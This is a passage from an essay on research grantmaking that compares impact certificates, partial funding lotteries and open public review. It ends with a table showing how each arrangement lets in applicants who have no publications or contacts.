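Paying afterwards does little to help illegible work, because the foundation still has to find out that the work did good. If it would notice only half of the successes in work like Daniel's, the investor's chance of being paid falls to 12.5 per cent and her expected payment to $30,000, so she won't invest $50,000. Investors will prefer projects whose success a buyer can see, much as funders do now.

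Certificates can also reward dangerous gambles. Suppose a project is equally likely to do $1 million of good or $3 million of harm, so that on average it does $1 million of harm. A foundation might still pay the investors $1 million if it goes well, and they lose only their stake if it goes badly, so they could profitably invest up to $500,000. To prevent this, buyers would have to refuse to reward successes that were bad bets at the start.

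Investors also have to believe that someone will buy the certificates. In 2023 a co-founder of one certificate market for AI safety was still asking donors to register their annual budgets. The market published only the total, which the co-founder considered crucial for motivating expert donors to share their donations. A large funder could help by promising a fixed sum in advance.

### Partial lotteries

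When a funder can't tell applicants apart, it can draw lots, and science funders have good reason to do so. Nicholas Graves, Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke (2011) studied panel scores for 2,705 Australian medical research proposals and estimated how often random differences between panel members would change the outcome. About 9 per cent of the proposals would always have won funding, 61 per cent never would have, and the other 29 per cent would have won or lost by chance. A partial lottery funds the first group, rejects the second and draws lots among the third.

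New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional research. Reviewers remove proposals that don't meet the standard, and grants are then awarded by lottery among the rest. Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants, and fewer than half replied. Of those, 63 per cent accepted the lottery for these grants and 25 per cent were against it, but only 40 per cent supported it for other kinds of grant. People who had won were more in favour than people who had lost. Most respondents said that the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications. The survey didn't test whether a lottery finds better research.

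Drawing lots among closely rated applicants only slightly lowers the average quality of those funded. If a funder's estimates for a group run evenly from 57 to 59 and it can support half of them, choosing the top half gives an average of 58.5 and a lottery gives 58. Even that half-point difference assumes the estimates are unbiased.

Such a narrow band would exclude Daniel, whose estimate is 54.6. A funder could instead admit everyone with at least a one in three chance of being above the bar of 58. Daniel would just qualify because his estimate is so uncertain, while someone with evidence as accurate as Ruth's would need an estimate of about 56. This rule gives people with noisy evidence a chance, but the funder expects some of the winners to fall short of the bar. It makes most sense for small first grants, where the funder can stop paying people who turn out to be weak.

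A lottery prevents a grantmaker from picking her friends out of the final group. She can still help them get into it.

### Open review

Another option is to let anyone comment on the applications. *Open Thread 441*, on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, advertised grantmaking.ai's first round in July 2026. The platform offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000, a public database of projects seeking funding, and a place to share reviews so that donors could coordinate. The 33 successful applicants received about $30,000 on average.

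The advantage is that information can come from people no funder would have thought to call. If Daniel applied, a researcher in another country whom he had helped could describe what he did. Many people also share the work of judging. Reviewing each of the 581 applications three times, at half an hour per review, would take one grantmaker about 870 hours, or nearly half a year of work.

Applicants with the most friends may get the most reviews. Critics may stay silent, because the applicant and their future colleagues can read what they write. Reviewers who see earlier opinions may copy them, particularly the negative ones. The platform could reduce these problems by hiding other reviews until a reviewer has posted her own, and by asking each reviewer how she knows the applicant. It will take a year or two to find out how the first round's grantees have done.

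### Who gets in

All eight arrangements can support somebody without publications. They don't all help somebody without contacts.

| Arrangement | What a stranger needs | Who could favour friends |
|---|---|---|
| Small first grants | An open application round | The grantmaker, at both stages |
| Regranting | A regrantor who notices her | Each regrantor |
| Speculation grants | One willing volunteer | The volunteer, at some risk to her budget |
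| Active grantmaking | A scout, a referral or a striking pitch | Grantmakers, scouts and referrers |
| Free housing | Freedom to move | Whoever chooses the residents |
| Payment afterwards | Savings or an investor | The buyers, who can at least see the work |
| Partial lottery | A place in the draw | Reviewers, when they decide who enters it |
| Open review | People willing to vouch for her | Groups of friends who review one another |

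Small grants with open applications and partial lotteries do most to widen access, because a stranger can get funded without a recommendation. Open review probably helps people whose contacts are outside the funders' circle, but not people with no contacts. Regranting, nominations and paid referrals mainly move favouritism from grantmakers to the people they trust. That can still be an improvement if those people know different applicants, but it changes little if they all work in the same few offices.

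A funder can check this easily by recording how it first heard of each grantee and whether anyone involved in the decision had already met them. Suppose it adds ten scouts and finds that 45 of its next 50 grantees already knew a grantmaker, the same number as in the previous 50. The scouts have saved the staff some time, but they haven't brought in more people from outside its network. The funder would do better to replace a few of them with people in cities where nobody on its staff has friends.
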